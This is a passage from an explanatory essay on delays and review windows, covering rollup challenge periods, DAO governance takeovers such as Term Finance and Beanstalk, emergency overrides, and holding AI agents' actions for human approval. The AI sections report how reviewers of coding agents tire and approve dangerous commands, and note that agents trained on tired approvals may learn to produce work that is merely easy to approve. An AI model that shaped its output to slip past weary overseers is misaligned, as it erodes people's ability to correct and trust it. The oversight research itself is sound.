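| 1 | People notice that validators are blocking transactions |
| 5 | Ethereum's community agrees on, writes and installs new software that removes those validators, known as a fork |
| 1 | The honest watcher submits the proof and wins the dispute |

Almost all of this is r, the fixed part of the formula. A five-day challenge period would end before the fork made it possible to object.

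The five days for the fork are a guess. L2BEAT says, as far as it knows, nobody has discussed the details of such a response. A reader pointed out that an earlier fork, which reversed a theft from a fund called The DAO, took nearly a month. If another fork took as long, a seven-day challenge period would be far too short.

The period can also end up shorter than intended. Arbitrum One, a large rollup, has a challenge period of about 6.4 days, according to Arbitrum. L2BEAT traces this to a setting based on a new Ethereum block every 13 seconds. When the interval fell to 12 seconds, the same number of blocks took less time.

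L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* lowered the minimum delay from seven days to five for rollups with the middle of its three ratings. The top rating still requires seven. Users of the middle-rated rollups already have to trust a committee that can change the code immediately, so L2BEAT no longer asks these rollups to withstand an attacker with most of the staked ether. One day covers attackers who bribe validators to leave out a proof, and the other four cover network failures. Four days is eight times the 12 hours that Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, gave as an upper limit based on past failures.

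A longer period also makes bribery more expensive, because the attacker has to pay validators at least as much as the watcher offers them for every block until the period ends. An hour contains 300 blocks, so an attacker with $10 billion can spend about $33 million per block for an hour, and the watcher has to offer more than that. L2BEAT's *Cont*, a continuation of the same discussion, gives the watcher's cost as $1.39 million for a 24-hour period and about $200,000 for seven days, so doubling the period halves the cost of defence. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), a paper from Offchain Labs, studies this contest in more detail.

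The wait also ties up money. *Base Azul Adds ZK Proofs to Ethereum Withdrawal Design* (Brooks, 2026) gives the example of a trading firm that moves $10 million a day from the rollup Base to Ethereum. With a seven-day wait, the firm can have $70 million in transit at any time, compared with about $10 million with a one-day wait. If it could earn 5 per cent a year on the extra $60 million, the longer wait would cost it $3 million a year.

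### Different waits for different risks

Base now sets the length of the wait by how much evidence supports a result. A secure chip can re-run the transactions and sign the result, and a separate program can produce a mathematical proof of it. According to Base's *Faster Withdrawals*, the wait is five days if only one of these supports the result and one day if both do. If the two conflict, the mathematical proof can override the chip.

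This fits the formula, because agreement between two independent checks lowers p. But two checks can share a mistake, just as Bybit's signers all relied on the same signing page. If both methods repeated an error in Base's rules, they could agree on a wrong result. The remaining day at least gives people a chance to notice the error.

With the costs in the earlier example and watchers who need 12 hours, the best delay depends on the probability of harm:

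| Probability that the action is harmful | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | None |

A tenfold increase in either the probability or the size of the harm adds about 28 hours, because both appear inside the logarithm. An action that is a hundred times as dangerous therefore needs only about 56 more hours of delay. For the safest actions, even the best delay would do slightly more harm than good.

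Setting longer delays for riskier actions requires a way to tell which actions are risky. British banks hold a payment for days only if they have reason to suspect it, and Lido's delay grows as more people object. Most software projects don't try to make this distinction. Tanaka and colleagues found that fewer than a tenth of Dependabot cooldowns set separate waits for major, minor and patch updates.

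Attackers will also try to qualify for any shorter wait, such as the one VS Code gives a few trusted publishers, whose extensions skip its two-hour delay. A record of honest releases is a sensible sign of low risk, but not if someone has stolen the publisher's account, which is how the attackers got into axios.

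## Whether anyone uses the time

A delay of the right length still fails if nobody looks at the pending action. In August 2026 an attacker filed a proposal to empty a vault on a public blockchain, left it publicly visible for six days and then carried it out. A seven-day timelock also protected the vault, but the proposal switched it off.

### Term Finance

Term Finance is a lending service on Ethereum. Its vaults pooled depositors' money, and managers called curators decided how to invest it. A curator's proposed change to a vault's settings waited seven days, during which depositors could vote to veto it. If they did nothing, the change went ahead, so their silence counted as consent.

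Depositors could vote only after converting vault shares into a separate voting token, and hardly any did. According to Nexus Mutual's *Term Finance Governance Takeover*, five veto votes between August 2025 and June 2026 drew no votes.

| Time in August 2026 (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17th, 05:21 | The attacker put 0.5 ether, roughly $1,000, into the main ether vault, then converted the shares into voting tokens |
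| 17th, 05:25 | The attacker filed a proposal containing 17 actions and voted for it |
| 21st | A second wallet filed proposals against five vaults that held USDC, a token worth about a dollar |
| 23rd, 06:25:35 | Voting on the first proposal closed, with no vote against it |
| 23rd, 06:25:47 | The attacker executed it. The first action cut the timelock from 608,400 seconds, just over seven days, to zero, and later ones sent 2,841.74 ether to the attacker |
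| 23rd, 06:47 | The five USDC vaults lost about $1.68 million |
| 23rd, 07:59 | The main vault's largest depositor converted 2,837 shares into voting tokens |

Sawinyh (2026), in *Term Finance*, read most of these times from the blockchain a few hours after the theft. Under Compound's timelock, the order to shorten the delay would itself have had to wait the full seven days, but under Term's it took effect at once.

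The attacker made the proposal look routine by copying the curator's usual title, "Veto strategy vault parameter change", and the usual text, which told depositors to vote yes if they wanted a veto. But BlockSec's *~$10.26M Lost* (2026) explains that the contract counted yes votes as support for the proposal's actions, so a depositor who followed the instructions to veto it would have voted for the theft.

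The attacker held a majority of the votes, with 0.485 of the 0.535 voting tokens in existence, or about 91 per cent, according to BlockSec. Sawinyh says the attacker had no majority, because the attacker owned only 0.017 per cent of the vault's shares. That figure is also right, but only voting tokens counted in the vote.

Term Labs, the developer, does not appear to have published a full post-mortem. The company had not explained why the delay and the veto failed, according to The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026), last updated on 19 October. OneKey's *Term Labs Says Affected Vault Fixed-Rate Lending Positions Have Been Restored* (2026) relays a Term Labs statement that the proposals had cut the delays to zero.

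Anyone who noticed the proposal might still have been unable to defeat it. BlockSec says the contract fixed everyone's voting power when the proposal was filed, so shares that depositors converted afterwards would not have counted. The only other voter had 0.05 tokens, and nobody had the role of cancelling a bad proposal. Depositors could probably still have withdrawn their money, since the attacker recalled all of it in a single transaction. Term Labs might also have been able to intervene, because it revoked the voting system's powers over the vaults after the theft.

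### Other takeovers and low turnout

Blockaid's *Governance Takeovers* counts seven such attacks between 9 June and 6 August 2026, with losses of about $22 million. Blockaid sells a service that checks proposals, but the incidents are on the public record.

Most of the money came from BonkDAO, a fund run by token holders. An attacker spent about $4.4 million on tokens to pass a proposal that was supposed to reward people for voting yes, but a hidden instruction in it moved about $20 million out of the fund. The proposal was public for about six days, as Term's was, and took effect as soon as it passed. At BarnBridge, a position worth $600 was enough to pass what looked like a routine upgrade, and about 50 users lost $777,000.

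The attacks continued in October, when a last-minute vote gave an attacker control of Hifi Finance and about $1 million in collateral moved, according to EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control*.

These attacks are cheap because few people vote in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), the projects run by token votes. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites average participation of 6.3 per cent in DAOs, compared with 70 to 80 per cent in traditional corporations. In *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (2025), 4.16 per cent of members voted or submitted proposals in the median DAO, and smaller DAOs tended to have higher participation.

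Turnout can be much higher. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) found that about 64 per cent of voting power was used in a group of DAOs on the Internet Computer blockchain. Because this is a share of voting power rather than of people, it can be high when a few large holders vote and most members don't.

### The chance of a catch

For a watcher to stop a harmful action, four things have to happen. The watcher has to notice it, understand that it is harmful, have the power to stop it and act before the deadline. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance of a catch is their product:

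P(catch) = P(notices) × P(understands) × P(can stop it) × P(acts in time).

Suppose a depositor has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a bad proposal, a 50 per cent chance of understanding it, an 80 per cent chance of being able to stop it and a 90 per cent chance of doing so in time. The chance that the depositor stops it in time is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 11 per cent.

| Situation | Notices | Understands | Can stop it | Acts in time | Chance of a catch |
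|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 30% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 11% |
| So much time that nobody who tries is late | 30% | 50% | 80% | 100% | 12% |
| An alert when someone files a proposal | 90% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 32% |
| An alert and a clear summary | 90% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 58% |
| Both, but no power to stop it | 90% | 90% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

The numbers are invented, and a longer delay would also give people more chances to notice. But lengthening a delay helps little when the problem is in another step. At Term, once the attacker had filed the proposal, a vote had almost no chance of blocking it, however many people read it.

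### Why many watchers can amount to none

If 100 depositors each had an independent 11 per cent chance of catching a bad proposal, at least one would almost certainly catch it. But their choices are not independent, because each can leave the work to the others.

Suppose that checking a proposal takes $20 worth of a depositor's time, and that each depositor expects to lose $100 if nobody checks. A lone depositor will check. When there are several, each would rather somebody else did it, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. If they all behave alike, each checks just often enough that the chance that none of the others checks is 20/100, or 0.2. Checking and not checking then both lose a depositor $20 on average, so nobody gains by checking more or less often.

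If q is the chance that any one of N depositors does not check, then q^(N−1) = 0.2, and the chance that nobody at all checks is

q^N = 0.2^(N/(N−1)).

The chance that no one looks rises with the number of depositors, from 4 per cent with two to 17 per cent with ten and almost 20 per cent with a thousand. The problem is worse if they share a fixed loss. When an expected loss of $1,000 is split among 100 depositors, each stands to lose only $10, and none of them will spend $20 to prevent it.

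Small depositors also cannot easily organise a veto or a collective exit at short notice, according to *vault governance and depositor led security best practices*, guidance from IPOR, another vault provider.

But shared responsibility does not fully explain what happened at Term, because one depositor seems to have owned almost all of the main vault and still did not react in time. The vault had about 2,838 shares on 17 August, and its largest depositor converted 2,837 after the theft. Perhaps this depositor expected the curators or Term Labs to be watching.

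### How watching wears people down

AI coding agents ask developers for permission before running many commands. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people approve requests carelessly, since most requests are harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding task. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more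 requests. An automatic checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

Anthropic was arguing for replacing most requests with that checker. The testers were not risking their own files, and they might be more careful at work. Low stakes are less likely to explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, because the stakes were the same throughout, though people who click through quickly would also reach their fiftieth request sooner.

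There are signs that people also review less carefully over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 people who each reviewed at least ten submissions, and reports that approval rose and scrutiny declined. Better code could explain part of the rise in approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, reports that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving instead of growing trust.

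Many people stop reviewing altogether. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff let its coding agent run any command that begins with "python", which can do almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and links 105 of them to the way people reviewed the agents' actions. In 80, users had approved everything in advance.

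Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that oversight "degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. Someone who mostly approves an agent's code loses some of the skill needed to judge it. Developers may then train the agent on approvals from tired reviewers, which teaches it to produce work that is easy to approve.

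One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts, often faster than anyone can follow, and the user must authorise its actions. Their position paper reviews other research and reports no experiment of its own. Anthropic's test supports the claim that attention fades within hours, but it can't show whether people lose skills over months.

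### Remedies and the evidence for them

Giving one person the job of watching pending changes removes the temptation to leave it to others. *Timelock protection*, from the documentation of TermMax, a different lending service despite the name, describes a guardian who can revoke a pending change during a wait of one day by default. Guardians need to be paid, and someone has to cover their holidays. No study appears to compare vaults with and without guardians, so the evidence comes from incidents. After an attacker spent $20,200 to win a vote on the Neutron blockchain, the operators of Neutron and a connected network halted both. The attacker had gained control of applications holding $9.5 million and got away with $1.8 million, according to White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*.

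**Automatic alerts.** Programs can apply simple rules without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. The same address had created every earlier proposal on Term's main vault, whereas the attacker's came from a contract six minutes old. A rule that flagged unfamiliar proposers would have caught it on 17 August without any analysis of the code. *Governance as an Attack Surface*, by the investment firm Sentora, describes a system that raises an alert when someone submits a risky proposal or one address suddenly gains a controlling share of the votes. It gives no figures for missed attacks or false alarms, and too many false alarms would tire people just as permission requests do.

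*Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (Anmol, 2026) suggests that software should list what a proposal changes, whatever its title. Such a list would have shown Term's depositors that the proposal cut a seven-day delay to zero. In 31 of the 290 reports about agents and files, people had approved a command without being able to tell what it would do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, hypothesizes that previewing a command's effects makes people review it more closely, but this is still untested.

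**Approval gates for rare, high-stakes actions.** Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans but 3 per cent of its requests for single actions. People may think harder about a few large decisions, though they may also reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask users to approve or reject a whole plan once instead of prompting them at each step.

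Sawinyh points out that requiring approval for every change would paralyse a vault whose depositors never vote. It makes more sense to keep silent consent for routine settings and require approval for changing the delay or sending money somewhere new. The approval threshold should be a percentage of all shares, including those of people who have never voted. Even then, a deposit of only about $350,000 would have met a 5 per cent threshold in Term's main vault, where the theft was worth $6.8 million. A threshold of half the shares would have left the decision with the largest depositor.

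Airport X-ray machines sometimes add a false image of a weapon to the scan of a bag, then tell the screener that it was a test. The supervisor learns how often that screener misses a threat, and the screener has a reason to keep looking even when no bag contains a real weapon. Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar tests for people who oversee AI agents, with a break, a change of task or retraining for those who miss too many. Anthropic's swapped commands were a test of this kind and measured attention, but nobody has yet shown that regular tests improve attention among people who supervise agents.

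A planted action must be harmless if the watcher approves it. It must also resemble real threats closely, or watchers will learn to spot only the fakes. A perfect score on a small test can mislead, because someone who catches 86 per cent of bad actions still has about a one in twenty chance of catching all 20 planted ones.

### What to measure

An organisation can record how many pending actions a watcher opened, questioned and cancelled. Suppose 200 changes passed through a queue last year, and the watcher opened 40, asked about three and cancelled none. If bad changes were no more likely to be opened than good ones, the watcher had at most about a one in five chance of catching a bad change, however good their judgement. The lack of cancellations could mean that every change was sound or that the watcher missed the bad ones, and planted tests can help to tell which.

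It also matters when the watcher opens a change. If that is usually on the sixth day of a seven-day delay, only one day is left to understand the change and act. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also tracking how long reviews take. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer as the actions get more complicated, the reviewer may have stopped paying attention.

Anyone who had checked Term's public record in June, before the attack, would have known that nobody was using the seven days. Five veto votes had ended without a single ballot, and the main vault had one registered voter, with 0.05 tokens.

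Counting how many items watchers open has drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the records to judge staff, and that people change their behaviour to suit a measure. For example, a watcher whose boss counts opened items can open every item without reading any.

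## Emergency overrides and ways around a delay

The Term Finance attacker used a vote to remove a seven-day delay. Many systems deliberately include an override, because repairing a mistake is sometimes urgent.

### A repair that had to wait

On 29 September 2021, an update to Compound's reward system took effect after a vote of 729,781 to none. A bug in it let some users claim far more of Compound's COMP tokens than they had earned. According to Tally, several people had checked the code beforehand and missed the bug.

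Any repair to Compound had to go through the same seven-day process of review, vote and timelock as the faulty update. The contract that paid out rewards held 280,000 COMP, which people at first thought was the most users could take. But the contract kept receiving tokens from Compound's reserve, and the amount at risk grew to about 480,000.

Within hours, a developer proposed a temporary fix that would have switched off all reward claims. It won the vote, but Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) explains that the developer cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other services that collect rewards for their users. A better fix took effect on 8 October, nine days after the bug. Users returned about 163,000 COMP, but about 190,000, worth roughly $60 million, remained missing.

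An instant route could have saved only the tokens that users had not yet claimed, and it would probably have been used for the stop-gap, with its damage to other services. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, called the bug a "wake-up call" to improve how changes are introduced, the news site Blockworks reported. Tally raised two other possibilities, a small emergency committee like the one at Compound's rival Aave and a fast track for votes with a shorter delay and a higher approval threshold. Beanstalk, a project that issued a token meant to stay at one dollar, had such a fast track when an attacker drained the project's funds six months later.

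### Beanstalk's emergency vote

Beanstalk gave votes to people who deposited tokens. An ordinary proposal needed a majority and could take effect only after voting closed. Under the emergency route, anyone could execute a proposal while voting was still open if it was at least 24 hours old and had two-thirds of the votes.

Stephens, in *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, describes the attack:

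1. On 16 April 2022 the attacker deposited enough tokens to file two proposals. One would donate $250,000 to Ukraine. The other would hand over Beanstalk's deposits, but it pointed to an address that contained no code yet, so nobody could read what it would do.
2. A day later the attacker borrowed more than $1 billion through a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction.
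3. The attacker deposited the borrowed money and received about 79 per cent of the votes.
4. The emergency route accepted the proposal, and the deposits went to the attacker, who repaid the loan.

Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept about $80 million. Shreves's *Governance Exploits in Disguise* calls an emergency route with no delay "by definition, a weapon". Beanstalk's route had a 24-hour delay, but the borrowed votes arrived after it ended. The developers noticed the proposal during the delay and later said they "thought it was very strange", according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*, but they did not realise it was an attack.

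The two-thirds threshold was supposed to make up for the shorter wait. Wide support is good evidence that a change is safe if the voters will have to live with it, but Beanstalk counted whatever deposits it held at that moment. Stephens recommends counting votes from a snapshot taken before voting opens, so that later deposits carry no votes. A gap of even a few seconds between the vote and its execution would also have stopped the flash loan attack, because the attacker had to repay the loan in the same transaction. Neither measure stops someone who buys the votes in advance, and Term's attacker won under a snapshot because hardly anyone else had registered to vote.

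Beanstalk then replaced its automatic system with a multisig, according to gmhacker.eth in *Hack Analysis*. Beanstalk Farms (2022) kept the 24-hour, two-thirds route, but the signers may refuse a result if a flash loan or another attack has distorted the vote. This lets people intervene before a vote moves money, but depositors now have to trust the signers.

### Nine signatures and a thief's ether

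The rollup Arbitrum One has a Security Council of 12 members who can change its core code immediately if nine of them sign. In April 2026 they used this power to freeze stolen money.

The thieves had attacked Kelp DAO, whose token rsETH is meant to represent staked ether. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, a law firm's briefing, explains that Kelp relied on a single verifier to confirm messages from other blockchains. On 18 April the attackers got the verifier to accept a fake message and received about $292 million worth of rsETH that was not backed by any ether. They exchanged some of it for ether on Arbitrum. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) gives the amount on Arbitrum as 30,766 ether.

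Normally only someone with an address's private key can move its ether. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council moved ether out of the thief's address without the key on the night of 20 April, US time. The council altered the contract that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum so that it could send a message that appeared to come from the thief's address. That message moved the ether to an address that only a vote of Arbitrum's token holders can unlock. The council restored the original contract in the same transaction.

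The main argument for the freeze is that the thief could have moved the money long before a vote finished. Robby Greenfield, replying on Arbitrum's forum, contrasted the freeze with Aave, where governance was too slow to adjust its lending settings while about $8 billion was exposed. The council itself acted more than two days after the theft, following what one member called "countless hours of debates", and the thief happened not to move the ether in that time.

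Greenfield approved of the freeze but pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address, and that nothing limits this power to recovering stolen funds. Another participant praised the council for acting within a narrow scope. Both have a point. The council moved one thief's money and then restored the original code, but its authority covers everything on Arbitrum. Several people asked the council to publish when it may use this power, who may request its use, and what it must report afterwards.

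Travers Smith adds that investigators could trace stolen money to the wrong person, who would then lose their own money. Courts might also order people who control such systems to move someone's assets. In 2023 the English High Court ordered the company behind Oasis, a lending service, to recover stolen assets by using a flaw in its code. Other people now have a reason to put pressure on council members, as they would on a cashier who knows the combination to a safe.

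### Good cause

US federal agencies have been able to override the usual delay in rulemaking since 1946. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that wants to make or repeal a rule must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to the significant ones. It can skip this process, known as notice and comment, for "good cause", meaning that the process would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The Justice Department's 1947 manual gives the example of an air accident that reveals a safety rule needs changing immediately.

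The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reports in *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) that agencies published 1,177 major rules, those with the largest economic effects, from January 2013 to January 2025. They issued 128 of them (11 per cent) without proposing them first. Of the 128, 116 were interim final rules, which take effect first and usually invite comments later, and agencies cited good cause for 82 of those. The other 12 were direct final rules, which take effect unless someone objects.

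Agencies issued most of these rules during the pandemic. They issued 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021, compared with between two and ten in ordinary years. GAO did not judge whether the agencies' reasons were sound. Agencies invited comments on all but one of the interim rules but never issued a final rule for 64 of the 116. When they did issue one, they nearly always recorded how they had considered the comments.

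*Access Denied* (2025), an analysis by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that six agencies skipped notice and comment for 182 of 591 final rules, or 31 per cent, between 20 January and 31 July 2025. The agencies cited good cause for nearly two-thirds of the 182 and gave no reason for a quarter. The 31 per cent does not show that agencies skipped the process more often than when GAO found a rate of 11 per cent, because the group counted rules of every size, as well as postponements of rules that agencies had already issued. Agencies often skip the process for minor rules. GAO reported in 2012 that agencies had issued about 44 per cent of nonmajor rules and about 35 per cent of major ones without a proposal between 2003 and 2010.

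There is better evidence that they used the exceptions for different purposes. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to skip notice and comment when repealing rules they considered unlawful, where they could claim good cause. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) found that few agencies had relied on that argument. But in July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency used the good-cause exception to give oil and gas companies more time to meet limits on methane emissions. Environmental groups sued, arguing that there was no emergency. In December, after the companies had already benefited from the extra time, the agency replaced the interim rule with a final one, and the court dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether using the exception had been lawful.

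Agencies also stretched other exceptions. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared in March 2025 that efforts to control immigration qualified for an exemption. When the Justice Department claimed the foreign affairs exception for a 2026 rule restricting immigration appeals, a federal court rejected the claim, noting that the argument would cover almost any immigration rule. The court struck down much of the rule, and the government has appealed.

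### Ways around without permission

Even without an override, people can avoid a delay by using a route it doesn't cover. This sometimes defeats the protection, and sometimes passes the risk to someone better able to judge it.

If a rollup makes users wait a week to withdraw, a user withdrawing $10,000 could get her money sooner by selling her claim to a lender, who pays her $9,990 immediately and collects the $10,000 a week later. If the lender could earn 5 per cent a year elsewhere, tying up the money for that week costs about $9.58. That leaves 42 cents to cover the risk that the withdrawal is invalid, so the deal is worthwhile only if the lender puts that risk below about one in 24,000.

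The lender can check the withdrawal within hours by re-running the rollup's transactions. The rollup still pays nobody until the week is over, so its other depositors keep their protection. In effect, the user pays $10 to pass the wait to someone who can assess the risk. This becomes dangerous if lenders stop checking and assume others have done it.

People who have staked their ether can also avoid the wait to withdraw it by borrowing against a token that represents it. Kelp's attackers borrowed about $236 million of ether this way from Aave and other lending services, using worthless rsETH. The risk passed to the services' depositors, who could not examine the loans because software made them automatically. By 30 April, other crypto projects and their founders had put together a relief fund of more than $300 million.

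Splitting a payment into smaller ones can avoid a delay, but the payer still bears the risk. Under India's proposed one-hour hold on first payments above 10,000 rupees, a scammer could ask for five payments of 9,900 rupees and collect 49,500 without a wait if the bank checked each payment separately. The bank could add up payments to the same new payee, but the scammer could then use five accounts. Adding up payments to all new payees would prevent this, but it would also delay someone paying a florist, a caterer and a photographer for a wedding.

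Traders can avoid a speed bump by using another exchange. Market makers there know that fast traders can reach them and can set their prices to allow for the risk. The shift seems to have done little harm on Euronext after Eurex introduced its delay, but after TSX Alpha introduced one, market makers on other Canadian exchanges lost more to better-informed traders. A trading halt, by contrast, is meant to stop everyone from selling. It loses much of its value if people can sell the same shares elsewhere, so the US market-wide halts apply to every exchange.

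### Fast to stop, slow to start

Compound lost about $60 million without an emergency route, and Beanstalk lost $182 million through one. If those losses were typical, an override that prevented every loss like Compound's would be worth having only if real emergencies were more than three times as common as successful abuses. Nobody has reliable figures for how often either happens, but a designer can reduce the damage from abuse by limiting what the override can do.

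The most useful limit on emergency powers is to let people stop an action quickly but make them wait to start one. Compound's pause guardian works roughly this way. Wrongly pausing Compound's rewards keeps users waiting, while wrongly approving a transfer can empty the service. Once someone has used an emergency power to stop the harm, the repair can go through the normal delay.

Stopping can also cause harm, which is why Compound's stop-gap was cancelled by its author. According to Compound Digest, a participant on Compound's forum suggested a rollback, which would undo a flawed update by restoring the previous version. This is safer than rushing in new code because people have already used the old version, but it wouldn't help if the old version had the same flaw.

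An emergency measure should expire unless the normal process renews it. Otherwise a few people could keep a service frozen indefinitely, and a temporary rule can become permanent because nobody gets round to replacing it. If interim rules had lapsed after a year, agencies would have had to decide what to do about the 64 they never followed up, though many of the pandemic rules had probably served their purpose by then. But a fixed expiry can end protection too early. Singapore's restriction orders stop after about six months even if the scammer is still calling.

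Someone other than the people who used the override should review it while the review can still change the outcome. That did not happen in the methane case, because the agency replaced its rule before the court ruled. For a similar rule on iron and steel plants, the same court combined the challenges to the interim and final versions and heard them together in May 2026, so it could still rule on the shortcut.

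Code can limit a council's emergency powers, for example by letting it pause withdrawals but not send money anywhere. However, people have to choose the permitted actions before they know what the emergency will be. Arbitrum's council froze the ether with a function that it added to the contract for that purpose. If its powers had been limited to a list drawn up beforehand, it might have been unable to act. Publishing conditions for using a broad power, as the forum participants asked, would make misuse easier to recognise but would not prevent it.

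## Holding an AI agent's actions for review

A company can hold an AI agent's actions in a queue, as Compound's timelock holds changes to its code. But an agent may add to the queue several times an hour, and a company may run hundreds of agents.

### One held action

Companies already let agents act on their behalf. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists customer service agents that issue refunds, accounting agents that pay invoices and coding agents that put new software on test servers. Some agents need a person to confirm every action, while others need no confirmation.

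Suppose an accounting agent has matched a £40,000 invoice to an order and is ready to pay it. The agent cannot reach the bank account directly, so it sends a request to a gateway, a separate program that controls the account. The gateway applies a rule set by the company. If the rule treats payments above £5,000 as high-stakes, the gateway holds the payment and alerts a reviewer. It pays the invoice if she approves, or cancels the payment and informs the agent if she refuses.

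Guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, recommends sorting actions by their impact and by whether anyone can reverse them. Low-risk, reversible actions run at once. Medium-risk actions also run, but the operator knows about them. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. The middle tier involves no wait, so the operator may learn of a mistake only after it has happened. Adding a delay window turns that tier into silent consent, as in this example:

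| Stakes | Example | What happens | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and reversible | Looking up a customer's past orders | Runs at once | Makes no difference |
| Medium | Refunding a £60 order | Staff get a notice and have 30 minutes to object | The refund goes ahead |
| High or irreversible | Paying a £40,000 invoice | Waits for approval | The request passes to a second reviewer, and the gateway cancels it after a day |

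AWS recommends that a review request include the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and a history of what the agent has done. It also advises setting a time limit, so that an absent reviewer does not leave the agent stuck. When the limit passes, the system should send the request to someone else or fall back on a safe default. For a payment, the safe default is usually not to pay. But if the agent needs to renew a security certificate that is about to expire, doing nothing could take the company's website offline.

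The gateway also needs to recheck the request just before it runs. A colleague may have paid the same invoice during the wait, or the agent may have changed the account number. Compound's timelock handles the second problem with its fingerprint, and a gateway can do the same.

### Carrying on with other work

The agent can do other work while it waits for the review. If a payment is held for an hour and the agent has four other jobs, only one of which depends on the payment, it can work on the other three.

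| Step | Work | What it needs first | Finished, if the agent stops for the review | Finished, if only dependent steps wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the invoice | 5 minutes | Nothing | Minute 5 | Minute 5 |
| Pay it | 1 minute | The review | Minute 66 | Minute 66 |
| Tell the supplier | 1 minute | The payment | Minute 67 | Minute 67 |
| Reconcile last month's bank statements | 40 minutes | Nothing | Minute 107 | Minute 45 |
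| Write last month's report | 10 minutes | The reconciliation | Minute 117 | Minute 55 |

The work takes 57 minutes without review. An hour's review adds 60 minutes if the agent stops, but only ten if it continues with steps that don't depend on the action under review.

Someone has to decide which steps are independent of the held action, and the agent may get this wrong. For example, it might forecast the company's cash during the hour by assuming that the payment will go ahead. If the reviewer then refuses the payment, the forecast will be £40,000 too low. A cautious gateway would also hold any step that reads or changes anything the held action would change.

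An agent could also do the work that depends on the reviewer's answer in a private copy, and discard the copy if the reviewer refuses. If that work takes an hour, and reviewers refuse as often as Claude Code users do, working ahead would waste about two minutes on average for a single action and 23 minutes for a plan. This wastes only computer time, but a reviewer who sees an hour of finished work may be reluctant to reject the decision behind it.

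### Deliberate pacing

Software developers face this problem when an agent chooses an outside component and then writes several parts of a program, with their tests, around it. By the time a developer looks at the result, changing the component would mean redoing much of the work. In *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*, Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026) propose "deliberate pacing", which means adjusting when and how an agent works so that people have a real chance to oversee it.

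Speed here means the amount of software produced per unit of time, and pace means how that speed varies. A team could let an agent run at full speed for two days and still stop it for ten minutes before it settles on a design. The team could also postpone later steps until a review is finished, or have the agent show intermediate results earlier.

A pause can come before the developer knows enough to judge. Frequent pauses also use up people's attention. A review at one stage cannot always make up for a missed review at another, because code that works may still do something the customer never asked for. Reichel and colleagues therefore do not recommend a fixed set of checkpoints.

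The proposal is a vision and is not based on an experiment. It draws on 20 sources about slowing down software development, eight of them academic. The researchers found the other 12 by searching Google for phrases such as "slow programming movement", which is likely to turn up people who already favour slowness. However, two of the 20 sources say that fast development is sometimes necessary.

Most of the 20 sources also assume that developers write the code themselves. A programmer who spends a day writing a feature can use that time to consider whether anyone needs it. An agent may write the same feature in minutes, but a person still needs time to think about whether it is needed. This is a good reason to expect that pauses could help, but it does not show that developers would use them to think.

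Reichel and colleagues plan to compare pauses before important decisions with continuous monitoring and with reviews afterwards. They will examine whether developers spot problems and can still influence the agent, and how much attention, time and rework each approach requires. Experiments covering whole projects would take a lot of effort, so they also intend to use project records, surveys and simulations.

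### Forty people reading

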